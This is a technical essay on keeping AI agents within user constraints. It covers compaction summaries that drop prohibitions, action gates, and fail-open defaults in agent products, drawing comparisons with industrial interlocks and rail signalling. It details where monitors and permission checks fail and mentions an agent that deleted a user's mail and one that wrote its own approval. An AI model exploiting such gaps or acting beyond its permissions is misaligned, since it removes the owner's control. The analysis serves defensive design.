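The details an agent will need later are not yet known when a judge reads the summary at compaction. Waiting to see what the agent does doesn't help in an ordinary pipeline, because the agent continues from the summary and any mistake in it already affects the agent's behavior. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue from the original history while another model call writes the summary, which yields a few steps of work that the summary could not have influenced.

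In tests of Slipstream, the agent completed an average of 2.1 steps in web browsing and 3.7 in programming before the summary was ready. A judge then gives the summary two scores from 0 to 10. One reflects how well the agent's steps pursue what the summary lists as unfinished, and the other reflects whether the summary contains the facts those steps rely on. If the scores average at least 7, Slipstream adopts the summary and appends the new steps word for word. Otherwise, it repairs the summary using the judge's explanation. The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in browsing and 5.4% to 8.5% in programming.

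The window is short, but most visible errors appear quickly. Chen, Pan and colleagues traced how soon a bad summary first changed the agent's behavior. In browsing, the change came within two steps in all cases. In programming, it came within three steps in 88% of cases and within six in 96%. The typical window therefore covers all browsing errors and 88% of programming errors, although the judge still has to recognize them.

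Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised task success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points across 12 combinations of model, task type and compaction threshold. It also cut total running time by 11.3% to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. In a test on programming tasks, running the two processes in parallel without the judge kept most of the time savings but left success rates roughly unchanged, so the gain in task success comes from the judge. Judges with two or three billion parameters kept most of that gain, so the judge does not need to be a strong model.

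These results concern information that the agent needs to finish a task. The check can miss a prohibition. Suppose an agent is reading through an inbox when compaction starts. It still has the full history, including the order not to delete anything, so it deletes nothing and keeps reading. None of its next steps depends on the order. The judge is instructed to assess the plan and the facts that the steps refer to, so a summary without the order could score 10 on both. Slipstream would then discard the history that contained the order, and the agent could start deleting. The 88% and 100% figures exclude such cases because they count only errors that had already shown up in behavior.

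The check can catch a prohibition if the agent happens to mention it. In one of the paper's examples, a summary turned an edit to one file into an edit everywhere. An agent with the full history would have noted that it should leave the second file alone, and a judge could have spotted the conflict. But an agent obeying a rule often has no reason to mention it.

Because Slipstream averages the scores, it adopts a summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for information (an average of 7), even though the instructions define a 4 as missing some key information. For rules about permission, a minimum score on each question would be safer.

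Slipstream has no evidence if the summary is finished before the agent completes a step, and no usable verdict if the judge's output is unreadable. When a repair fails, it falls back on ordinary compaction, which adopts a summary without any check, so in some of the hardest cases the verdict is unknown and the agent continues anyway. The method also needs spare room in the context window, because the agent keeps adding to the old history while the summary is being written. A pipeline that compacts only after an overflow error doesn't have that room.

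### Testing the action instead of the text

An action gate can enforce a rule that has disappeared from the prompt. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on a simulated airline help desk whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

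Each gate is a short program that takes the tool's name, the details of the request and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It changes nothing and calls no model. When a gate rejects a request, the tool does not run and the agent receives the reason, so it can try something else. The four gates blocked cancellations the fare rules did not permit, baggage changes that broke the allowance, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not read first.

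With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs each. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with 750 runs each, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The gates also helped in a task where a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

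Program code gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. The cancellation gate made 161 blocks, all correct. The baggage gate made 42, and 40 of these blocked a change that the correct solution required. Success rates rose when Reddy and colleagues removed any gate other than the one for cancellations. A programmer who writes a gate is rewriting a rule and, like a summarizer, can make it too strict or too loose, or attach it to the wrong thing.

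An agent may still fail to finish its task after a gate correctly blocks an action. In one task, the agent kept hitting a gate and failed all five attempts. Gates brought no benefit in a retail version of the test, where the tools already refuse many forbidden requests.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies gates that test whether an action will work as written. They do not check permission, so a valid command to delete a mailbox would pass even if nobody had authorized it. The study is still useful here because it shows how a gate can handle uncertainty.

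His first gate examines commands that an agent wants to run in a terminal. It checks the syntax, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts the options in the command. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the options check, which relies on incomplete help pages. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands on their own. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking commands that fail either of those two checks and only issuing a warning when the options check fails. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing more errors, but the test contained no invalid options of that type.

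The second gate covers edits to program files. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has since added a line above them, the edit lands in the wrong place without an error. Such shifts corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. Althoubi's gate looks for the text the edit is meant to change and refuses the edit if it finds no close enough match or several similar ones. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits after the file had changed, compared with 98% for a more lenient method.

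When a check is inconclusive, the terminal gate lets the command through and the edit gate refuses the edit. Both choices are reasonable, because a wrong command option often produces an error message that the agent can act on, while a misplaced edit usually produces none. Breaking a constraint is more like misplacing an edit. When the agent trashed Yue's mail, for example, there was no error for her mail program to report.

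A constraint gate has no clear answer when it cannot reach the database, when nobody has recorded a fact it needs, or when its own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the action if they crash. A gate can also miss actions that bypass the function it is attached to. Yue's agent ran commands to trash mail in bulk, and a gate attached only to an email tool's delete function would not have checked them.

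### One exact rule and one vague rule

The four checks perform differently depending on how precise a rule is. Suppose the owner of an inbox gives an agent an exact rule, "do not delete anything in this inbox until I confirm", and a vague one, "leave anything sensitive alone".

| Check | Exact rule | Vague rule | Typical reasons for an unknown verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflight check | Finds the wording if the rule is registered | Finds the wording if the rule is registered | Unreadable registry, or only a paraphrase in the prompt |
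| Judge | Usually reaches a clear answer | May depend on how the judge reads "sensitive" | Low confidence, or two judges disagree |
| Slipstream | Can miss the loss while the agent is only reading | Can notice the loss if the agent is using the rule | No steps to compare, or a failed repair |
| Action gate | Blocks deletion without a recorded confirmation | Has nothing definite to test | Missing data, or a crash |

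The preflight check handles both rules equally well because it does not interpret them, but it has to include the vague rule more often. The exact rule matters only when the agent can delete mail. The word "sensitive" could affect archiving, forwarding and perhaps even reading, so the vague rule takes up space in almost every prompt.

Suppose a judge reads a summary that says "the user must approve deletions in the work inbox". If that is the right inbox, the exact rule has survived. But if the vague rule has become "avoid deleting medical and financial mail", judges might disagree. One might accept this as a fair explanation of "sensitive", while another might object that it leaves out private letters and allows the agent to forward a medical report. Neither is clearly wrong, because the original rule did not specify what it forbade. A stronger judge would not solve this, because only the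 owner knows what the rule was meant to cover.

Slipstream may do better with the vague rule. An agent that is only reading mail has no reason to use the rule about deletion, but it may skip a letter from a hospital because the letter looks sensitive, and say so in its reasoning. If the summary has dropped the vague rule, the judge can see that the reasoning and the summary don't match.

The action gate reverses this again. For the exact rule, it needs to look up whether the owner has confirmed the deletion. That confirmation must come from a message the owner sent, not from text a model wrote, such as the approval a model wrote for itself in Wang and colleagues' inbox test. For the vague rule, a programmer could block the deletion of emails from listed senders, but that would be a new, narrower rule. Asking a model to classify each email would cover more cases but bring back the judge's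 uncertainty.

The preflight check, the judge and the gate all depend on someone having identified the rule, so all three may miss a rule that is not in the registry. Slipstream needs no list of rules, so it is a useful addition despite its blind spot for prohibitions. For the exact rule, a gate that covers every way of deleting mail makes the other checks much less critical, because an unknown verdict about the summary can no longer lead to a deletion the owner has not confirmed. The vague rule has no such protection, so if the pipeline cannot verify whether that rule survived, it has to decide what the agent may still do.

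## What existing agent software does when a check gives no answer

The action gates that Reddy and colleagues tested let an action through when the gates' own code crashes, and other agent software often does the same when a check gives no answer. The broadest evidence comes from *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's mail.

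The researchers examined 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. At some, the model does work for the user, such as writing a report. At others, it checks another model's work, for example by judging whether a proposed command is allowed. Of all the outputs, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those take effect without a person seeing them first.

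### Finding checks that nobody wrote

Reading a program's code shows which checks exist but not which are missing, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent description of what each program should check. They divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol and each with access to different material.

The first agent read the code around a call and described what the call was for, leaving out how the current code did it. Every statement in the description had to remain true even if someone replaced the prompt, the parser and the fallback. The second agent saw only this description and used it to derive an expected contract, a list of conditions that must hold before the call, in the request and after the reply. The agent could include a condition only if it could give an example of something going wrong without that condition, and only if the condition would not reject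 legitimate behavior.

A third agent saw the code but not the expected contract, and listed what the program enforced. The fourth compared that list with the expected contract. For instance, if a model chooses the next tool, the expected contract requires the program to confirm that it had offered that tool. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted the names of tools it had not offered.

Only 5.3% of call sites in these systems met their whole expected contract, although 82% had code checks both before and after the call. The standard is strict, because call sites had five or six conditions on average and failed if they missed one. But near misses don't explain the low rate, since the median call site met only a third of its conditions. Most programs checked the form of a reply, such as whether it was readable, but did less to check whether the proposed action was acceptable.

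An expected contract is a judgment about what software should do, and other analysts might have written somewhat different ones. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every expected contract without seeing the code and agreed closely, but they were reviewing an agent's draft, which makes agreement easier than if each had written the contracts from scratch. The first agent saw the code, so its descriptions could carry over the program's omissions. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the code, but excluding them changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point.

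### Failures that count as approval

Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems. In these cases the program should have rejected an invalid reply, but it substituted a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. They made up only about 9% of all unmet conditions but accounted for 57 of the 130 cases (44%) in which the code permitted behavior that the expected contract ruled out.

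Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an optional safety feature that uses a model to check whether an action complies with a security policy before the agent uses a tool. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the program returns "allow". If the tool has no policy, the model judges the action against an empty one. Five of the six ways the check can end allow the action, and only a readable reply can lead to a denial.

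Two later guards in Gemini CLI would block the action if the check reported an error, but no error reaches them because the feature has already turned every error into an ordinary approval. The system as a whole therefore fails open, even though a developer who tested the two guards separately would correctly find that both fail closed. A separate "unknown" result would let the later guards respond. Weng and colleagues examined one fixed version of each program, so later releases of Gemini CLI may behave differently.

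One check can also fail closed for some problems and open for others. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a model screen each topic that a user proposes. The model should reply "Yes." if the topic is acceptable, or "No." with a reason if it is not. If the program hits an error, it rejects the topic. But it approves any reply that does not begin with "No", including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer, so a test that simulated only a crash would miss the problem.

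The figure of 146 includes cases other than permission checks that let actions through. JARVIS, which hands tasks to other AI models, makes no tool call when a reply does not contain "yes". The study counts this case because the program replaces an invalid answer with a default. The total therefore overstates how often a failed check gives an agent more freedom.

Weng and colleagues also looked for security consequences in the 146 cases. In 23 of them, the output could cause harm, but fixing the fail-open handling would have narrowed the route to that harm in only one case and closed it in none. An attacker who can steer a model's reply can usually get a well-formed harmful answer, so does not need a malformed one. The analysis covered only harm from bad replies and excluded features that are off by default, so it gives little indication of what happens when a checker is offline and an agent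 is about to break a rule it has lost.

### What current products do by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach hooks, which are programs that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. A hook can serve as an action gate by exiting with code 2, which blocks the call. By default, Claude Code lets the call continue if the hook crashes, times out, returns unreadable output or cannot start. Exit code 1, the conventional signal that a program has failed, does not block the call either. If a developer mistypes the path to a hook, the gate never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the session.

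When a hook fails, the call still has to pass Claude Code's normal permission checks, which may deny it or ask the user. If a hook runs a command or contacts a web server, developers can set it to block the call when it fails. On Windows, some hooks block on failure without this setting, but they stop doing so once the developer installs Git for Windows. A company that wants the same behavior on every machine should therefore choose the setting explicitly.

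Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has the opposite default for timeouts. If a developer's function takes too long to check a tool call, the toolkit blocks the call. For a similar check on user prompts, Anthropic explains that the function might be "a policy gate that must not fail open". Many command hooks are also policy gates, but others only format code or send notifications, and blocking work whenever one of those fails would be a nuisance.

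Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, fails closed much more consistently. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the classifier can run on Anthropic's servers as part of the agent's own requests. If the server's check times out or returns an unreadable result, Claude Code denies the action.

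Claude Code also distinguishes a missing verdict from a finding that an action is unsafe. Sometimes a separate safety filter blocks the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and to continue with other tasks, because a retry would trigger the filter again. A retry may work after a timeout, though. If ten responses in a row receive no verdict from the server, Claude Code stops the turn, a limit that earlier versions didn't have.

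Auto mode makes an exception for reports from subagents, the helper agents that the main agent delegates work to. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is reasonable, since the subagent's actions have already gone through the same permission process and withholding the report would not undo them.

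DefenseClaw, a Cisco security product, adds hooks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These hooks ask a gateway, a separate program, whether an action may proceed. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings for an unreachable gateway and for a malformed answer. Both settings allow the action by default and print a warning. For regulated systems that serve several customers, Cisco recommends blocking in both cases. For strict systems that serve one customer, it recommends blocking after a malformed answer but continuing when the gateway is down, so a gateway crash would remove the check.

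DefenseClaw also has an older "fail mode" setting for Claude Code and Codex. A configuration file may set it to "closed", but the hooks ignore it, so an administrator who reads the file could wrongly conclude that failed checks block actions. Disconnecting the gateway in a test would quickly reveal the mistake.

A plugin for OpenClaw that uses the Prisma AIRS scanning service blocks by default when a scan fails because of an error, a timeout or a network fault, according to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*. The plugin then records a result marked "scan-failure", which later hooks can use to block sensitive tools. It also refuses to start if it is set to fail closed but let the model decide whether to scan. If the model skipped the scan, the plugin would have no failure to detect, a problem that few other designs address.

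| Product and setting | Error or unreadable answer | Timeout or unreachable checker | Missing rule or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's optional check, version studied | Allows | Allows if the request fails | Uses an empty policy |
| Claude Code hook, default | Continues to normal permission checks | Continues to normal permission checks | Continues if the script is missing |
| Claude Code hook set to block | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks if the script is missing |
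| Claude Code auto mode | Denies | Denies | Relies on the classifier's other rules |
| DefenseClaw, default | Allows with a warning | Allows with a warning | Allows if the answer names no action |
| Prisma AIRS plugin, default | Blocks | Blocks | Rejects settings that let the model skip a scan |

Gemini CLI has a separate policy engine that applies written rules. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule that asks the user for approval becomes a denial when the program runs without a user present, which is a sensible default for unattended work. Google also warns that policy files stored in a project's own folder currently have no effect, so if a team wrote a rule there forbidding a command, Gemini CLI would not apply it.

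### Why developers let actions through

Cisco fails open mainly to preserve availability. If its gateway restarts, a strict hook stops a programmer's tools from working, which Cisco considers worse than a brief gap in monitoring. That is reasonable when the programmer is watching the agent and can undo its changes. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can delete mail while its owner is asleep. Cisco recommends stricter behavior for regulated systems because of a similar difference in risk.

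Weng and colleagues also found that the programs they examined most often responded to a model's reply by trying to extract a usable answer (557 constraints) or by handling errors and retrying (479). Checks that a value was on an approved list or within a range appeared only 114 times. Recovery code is useful when a model wraps a correct answer in extra text, but in a permission check it can treat a malformed answer as an approval.

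Each separate classifier request sends part of the conversation to another model and waits for a reply, so Claude Code skips the classifier for most file reads and for ordinary edits in the working folder. Most Claude Code hooks can run for ten minutes, but those that check a user's prompt are limited to 30 seconds because a stuck hook would hold up the whole session. A shorter limit reduces waiting but produces more unknown verdicts, so a slow network can effectively disable a check that fails open.

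Some developers may also worry about false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may sometimes block harmless actions, and blocking on every failure adds to these interruptions. Some hooks use exit code 1 only to print a warning. Setting them to block on failure would make each warning block an action unless the developer rewrote the script.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the mode in its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though those users may have been more productive to begin with. Auto mode denies actions that receive no verdict, so the figure does not support failing open. If anything, it suggests that a product can fail closed and still attract customers who want fewer interruptions, provided that its checker usually answers.

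Blocking can also make an agent do more work, so developers have to consider what happens after a block. Claude Code runs one kind of hook when the agent is about to finish, and blocking at that point sends the agent back to work. If a broken hook blocked every attempt to finish, the agent would keep working on a problem it could not fix. Claude Code therefore ignores the block-on-failure setting for these hooks.

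### The case for denying by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. An unknown verdict is not an explicit grant, so under this principle the action should not proceed.

They reason that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful approvals. A user whose legitimate request is refused complains, and someone fixes the problem. If the system wrongly allows a request, everything appears to work, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, suppose a developer mistypes a hook path in Claude Code. With the block-on-failure setting, the developer finds the error at the first command the hook should check. By default, the agent keeps working, and the developer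 might not look into the error notice until the agent has done something the hook should have stopped.

Cisco makes nearly the same argument about malformed answers, saying that they probably indicate a misconfiguration and that blocking makes the problem impossible to ignore. Yet DefenseClaw allows actions after malformed answers by default, and Cisco recommends this for programmers' laptops and automated build systems. Somebody may see the warning on a laptop, but often nobody is watching an automated build, so Cisco's reasoning seems to favor blocking there.

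The 1975 principle assumes that refusing is safe, which is untrue of a hook that prevents an agent from finishing. It also assumes that someone will notice the refusal and correct the mistake, but an agent may instead look for another way to do the same thing.

### When the checker has lost the rule too

Denying by default helps only when the check gives no answer. A checker that has itself lost a constraint can return a clear approval, and this can happen in Claude Code's auto mode. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the instruction, even if the agent judges that the review is finished. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not store such instructions as rules. The classifier rereads them in the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them for the classifier as well as the agent.

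The remedy for a missing verdict can itself remove the constraint. Suppose a user begins a long session by telling the agent not to push (upload) any code to the shared repository. When the conversation grows too long for the classifier to review, Claude Code has no verdict on the agent's next attempt to push, so it correctly denies it. It then compacts the conversation so that the classifier can work again. If the summary omits the user's instruction, the classifier may approve a second attempt, because its default rules allow most pushes to the repository in use.

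Anthropic advises users who want a firm guarantee to add a deny rule. Claude Code applies the rule in every mode and keeps it in its settings, where compaction cannot remove it. A deny rule stays in force until someone changes it, so it suits a permanent ban better than a temporary one. An "ask" rule is closer to an instruction like Yue's because it makes Claude Code request approval each time. Both kinds of rule can match a command as the agent wrote it, so they may miss a different command with the same effect.

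Another Claude Code setting, "don't ask" mode, comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. The agent can take actions that never need approval, such as reading files in its working folder, and actions the user approved in advance. Claude Code denies nearly everything else without waiting for an answer. Losing an instruction from the conversation cannot add anything to the approved list. However, if the list already includes deletion, this mode will not enforce a chat instruction to wait before deleting.

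## What industrial interlocks show about stopping by default

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle assumes that refusing is safe and that somebody will fix the cause. Factories and railways have relied on the same two assumptions for generations, and their accident records show what happens when either assumption is wrong.

An interlock prevents an action until a certain condition holds. On a power press, for example, a switch on the guard door cuts the drive whenever the door is open, so the press cannot close on someone's hand. A press at rest is in its safe state, meaning it cannot cause the harm that the interlock guards against. European rules also require such a guard to fail closed when part of it is missing or faulty. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study for German accident insurers, quote a requirement that the fault must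 prevent the machine from starting or stop its moving parts.

Railway signals also default to stop. A small current runs through a section of track and holds a relay in position. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire has the same effect. The relay cannot distinguish the two, but red is the right response to both. When lightning interrupted three track circuits at Hermalle-sous-Huy in Belgium in June 2016, three signals turned red, according to *Collision between a passenger train and the rear of a freight train* (Investigation Body for Railway Accidents and Incidents, 2017).

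Stopping by default works only for faults that cut the current. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a leftover wire fed current into a relay while a train stood on the track. The next driver got a signal to proceed and ran into that train. *Summary of Learning 9* (2023), a British review of signalling failures, attributes the accident to inadequate working practices during a resignalling project. Even a fail-closed design can therefore wrongly give permission to proceed, much as a judge can approve a summary that has lost a rule.

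### Hidden failures and spurious trips

Engineers call a failure dangerous if it leaves the interlock unable to act when needed, as when a guard switch sticks in the "closed" position. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, divide these failures by how they are discovered. An automatic self-test finds a dangerous detected failure and raises an alarm, while a dangerous undetected failure stays hidden until a scheduled test, called a proof test, or a real emergency.

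A safe failure stops the machine when there is no danger. If the wire to the guard switch breaks, the press stops even though the door is shut. Engineers call this a spurious trip. The equivalent in an agent pipeline is a spurious halt, where the pipeline stops even though the constraint had survived or no violation would have followed.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, measures hidden failures by the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the interlock will not work when it is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand derive simple formulas for it in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. The chance that a single sensor fails during one interval is about λT. A sensor that fails is out of action for half the interval on average, so its average probability of failure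 on demand is about λT/2.

In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can stop the machine, so protection is lost only if both have failed. The chance of that at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. In two-out-of-three voting, the machine stops when any two of three sensors trip, so protection is lost once two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high, or about (λT)².

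We use λ = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year. A sensor then has a hidden failure about once in 50 years, and a plant with 25 sensors would find a dead one roughly every two years. For spurious trips, we assume that each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years and that a technician replaces it within a week. For all the figures in the table, we assume that sensors fail independently.

| Machine stops when | Probability of failure on demand | With λ = 0.02 a year, T = 1 year | Spurious trips |
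|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor calls for it | λT/2 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two sensors calls for it | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 (1 in 7,500) | Once in 5 years |
| Both of two sensors call for it | λT | 0.02 (1 in 50) | Once in about 2,600 years |
| Any two of three sensors call for it | (λT)² | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) | Once in about 870 years |

One-out-of-two voting is the safest arrangement, but it has twice as many spurious trips as a single sensor because either sensor can cause one. Two-out-of-three voting almost eliminates spurious trips, though it is three times as likely as one-out-of-two to fail on demand. A spurious trip then requires a second sensor to give a false alarm before a technician replaces the first, so the trip rate is about 6s²R, where s is each sensor's false alarm rate and R is the repair time. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes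 that such formulas assume every safe failure is revealed, for example by an alarm when sensors disagree.

A system that stops only when two sensors agree is less safe than one with a single sensor. A pipeline that blocks an action only when two judges agree that a rule is missing has the same weakness, even though a second judge sounds like extra caution.

### Common causes and judges with the same blind spots

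Sensors on the same machine can share a power supply, a manufacturing fault or a technician who calibrates them all wrongly. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of failures disables every sensor at once. For two-out-of-three voting, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula becomes ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2.

With β = 10%, the probability in the example rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0013, and common causes account for three quarters of it. Voting then makes the system about 8 times safer than a single sensor, instead of 25 times. In Lundteigen and Rausand's own example, which uses more reliable sensors, common causes account for about 87% of the total. Better sensors increase this share because they reduce independent double failures more than shared ones.

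A third sensor does not reduce the risk from shared causes. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formulas, in which the common-cause terms are identical for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting. In the example, the two arrangements are almost equally safe, at 0.0011 and 0.0013. Shared causes also make spurious trips more frequent. If a tenth of false alarms affect all three sensors, the machine trips spuriously about once in 90 years instead of once in 870.

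The same arithmetic applies to several model judges checking a summary. Suppose each judge misses 10% of lost rules. If their errors were independent, a pipeline that stopped when either of two judges objected would miss 1%, and one that required two objections out of three would miss 2.8%. But if 4 of those 10 percentage points come from weakened rules that every judge accepts, such as "user prefers to review major deletions", the figures rise to 4.4% and 5.1%, and adding judges cannot bring either below 4%.

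Judges are likely to share blind spots, because they read the same summary and compare it with the same list of constraints. Using models from different companies may help with errors of interpretation, but it doesn't help when a rule is missing from the list. After one or two judges, adding a different kind of check, such as an action gate, would probably help more than adding another judge.

### What happened when software replaced the interlocks

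Designers sometimes remove an independent check because the main system seems reliable. The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if its settings were dangerous. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the next model, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died.

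Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, reported that the older Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors. On the Therac-20, the error blew fuses and hurt nobody, so that machine's good record was partly due to the hardware interlocks that AECL removed from the Therac-25. A company could make the same mistake with an agent that has never deleted anything without permission. If a gate blocked the agent's attempts, its clean record is no reason to remove the gate.

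The Therac-25 stopped when it detected certain problems, but it stopped often, its messages were cryptic, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" after it had already given a patient an overdose. The operator, used to such interruptions, pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose.

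### Guards that workers bypass

Factory workers often disable guards that get in their way. Apfeld and colleagues surveyed 940 people, mostly safety professionals, who estimated on average that about 37% of protective devices were bypassed, either permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by companies gave a lower estimate of nearly a third. Of the reasons respondents gave for bypassing, 43% concerned time, such as working faster or meeting production targets.

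The researchers also collected details of 202 machines with bypassed guards. Bypassing a guard took about 12 minutes on average and usually needed no special tool. Workers often did it for one task, such as setting up the machine, but in 69% of cases they left the guard bypassed when the machine went back to automatic operation. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators come to see a bypass as harmless because usually nothing happens.

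Of the machines on which workers had bypassed a guard for setup or automatic operation, 30% to 40% had no mode that let them do the job safely with the guard working. Telling these workers to follow the rules would not have helped.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, conducted by the German accident insurers between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier study counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in all industries. In wood and metal companies, the later figure was 39.6%. Most respondents believed that bypassing had become less common over the past decade, but comparing the two surveys cannot confirm this.

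Finding and clearing faults was the most common occasion for a bypass, named by 63.3% of respondents. This makes spurious trips particularly harmful, because each one gives workers another fault to clear and another reason to disable the guard. About 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for less obstructive devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise leave the way clear.

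DGUV also found that 36.8% of respondents from companies that tolerated bypassing reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Careless companies may have more accidents for other reasons, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference. Both surveys rely on estimates, and neither separated false alarms from other kinds of obstruction. They still suggest that a pipeline's designers should count spurious halts as a safety problem, since users who switch off an agent's approval prompts have much the same motive as machine operators who bypass interlocks to save time.

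### Accidents after a signal fails safe

The response to the lightning at Hermalle-sous-Huy began with stopping the trains. To keep traffic moving after a signal fails, railways let drivers pass it under special rules, a practice called degraded working. At the type of signal involved in the accident, the driver had to stop, fill in a form and then proceed slowly enough to stop for anything visible ahead.

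Technicians restored one of the two tracks by about 8:50 pm, but a circuit on the other was still out two hours later. A freight train stopped at the red signal on that track, and its driver completed the form and continued at about 12 km/h. A passenger train reached the previous station stop nine minutes after the freight train had, travelling at about 112 km/h. Its driver acknowledged the warning that the next signal was red but did not brake. The passenger train passed the red signal and hit the back of the freight train at about 88 km/h.

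The Investigation Body for Railway Accidents and Incidents concluded that the driver was probably not fully alert. Other drivers told the investigators that the signal was usually green at that hour. The signal had no equipment to brake a train that passed it at red. The on-board warning system made no sound there, and the driver was supposed to notice the silence. The signal had failed safe, but stopping the train then depended on the driver doing something unusual at the end of a routine run.

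On 1 May 2024, a signaller at Redcar in north-east England overrode an interlock that was working correctly. The signaller had opened a level crossing to let waiting traffic through and then forgotten about it. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) explains that the interlocking detected the open gates and held the signal at red. But the panel lamp that should have confirmed the red signal had burned out, so the signaller concluded that the equipment was faulty and authorized the train to pass the signal. The train hit a car at 23 mph and broke the driver's ribs.

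The rule book required the signaller to check that the gates were closed, which the signaller could have done by looking out of the window. But three weeks earlier, a manager had asked the signaller to explain a two-minute delay, and the signaller told investigators that this had drawn attention to the need to avoid delays. The train driver also approached too fast to stop in time, partly because the signaller had mentioned only the other crossing on the route. A halted pipeline that reports only "check failed" could mislead its operator in the same way. If the check finds that a rule is missing, the message should name the rule.

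Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2025), warns of a similar habit called "reset and go", in which a driver resets the automatic system that stopped the train and continues without the signaller's permission. ORR says the latest equipment reduces this risk. In Ireland, RAIU's *Investigation into SPADs on the IÉ network* (2016) reviewed 45 cases of trains passing signals at danger. Among those during degraded working, RAIU found several instances of poor communication between staff, and third parties' actions contributed to most of the incidents.

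Accident reports leave out the many trains that pass failed signals safely, so they cannot show how much degraded working adds to the risk. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate this kind of added risk for industrial equipment. In a system with two sensors, running without any protection during a month-long repair adds 57 times as much to the probability of failure as all the hidden failures do. Stopping the plant for the repair removes this addition. An operator whose agent has lost its checker also has to choose between stopping and running unprotected, and running through a short outage could add more risk than months of small errors by a working checker.

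### Machines that cannot safely stop

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by switching off, so engineers make its essential systems fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. Airliners have several flight computers and more than one hydraulic system, so that if one fails, the others can take over. If the speed sensors on an Airbus A330 disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the controls switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections, but the pilots can still fly the aircraft.

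Continuing to operate can also be dangerous. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected as designed, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night. They put a flyable aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

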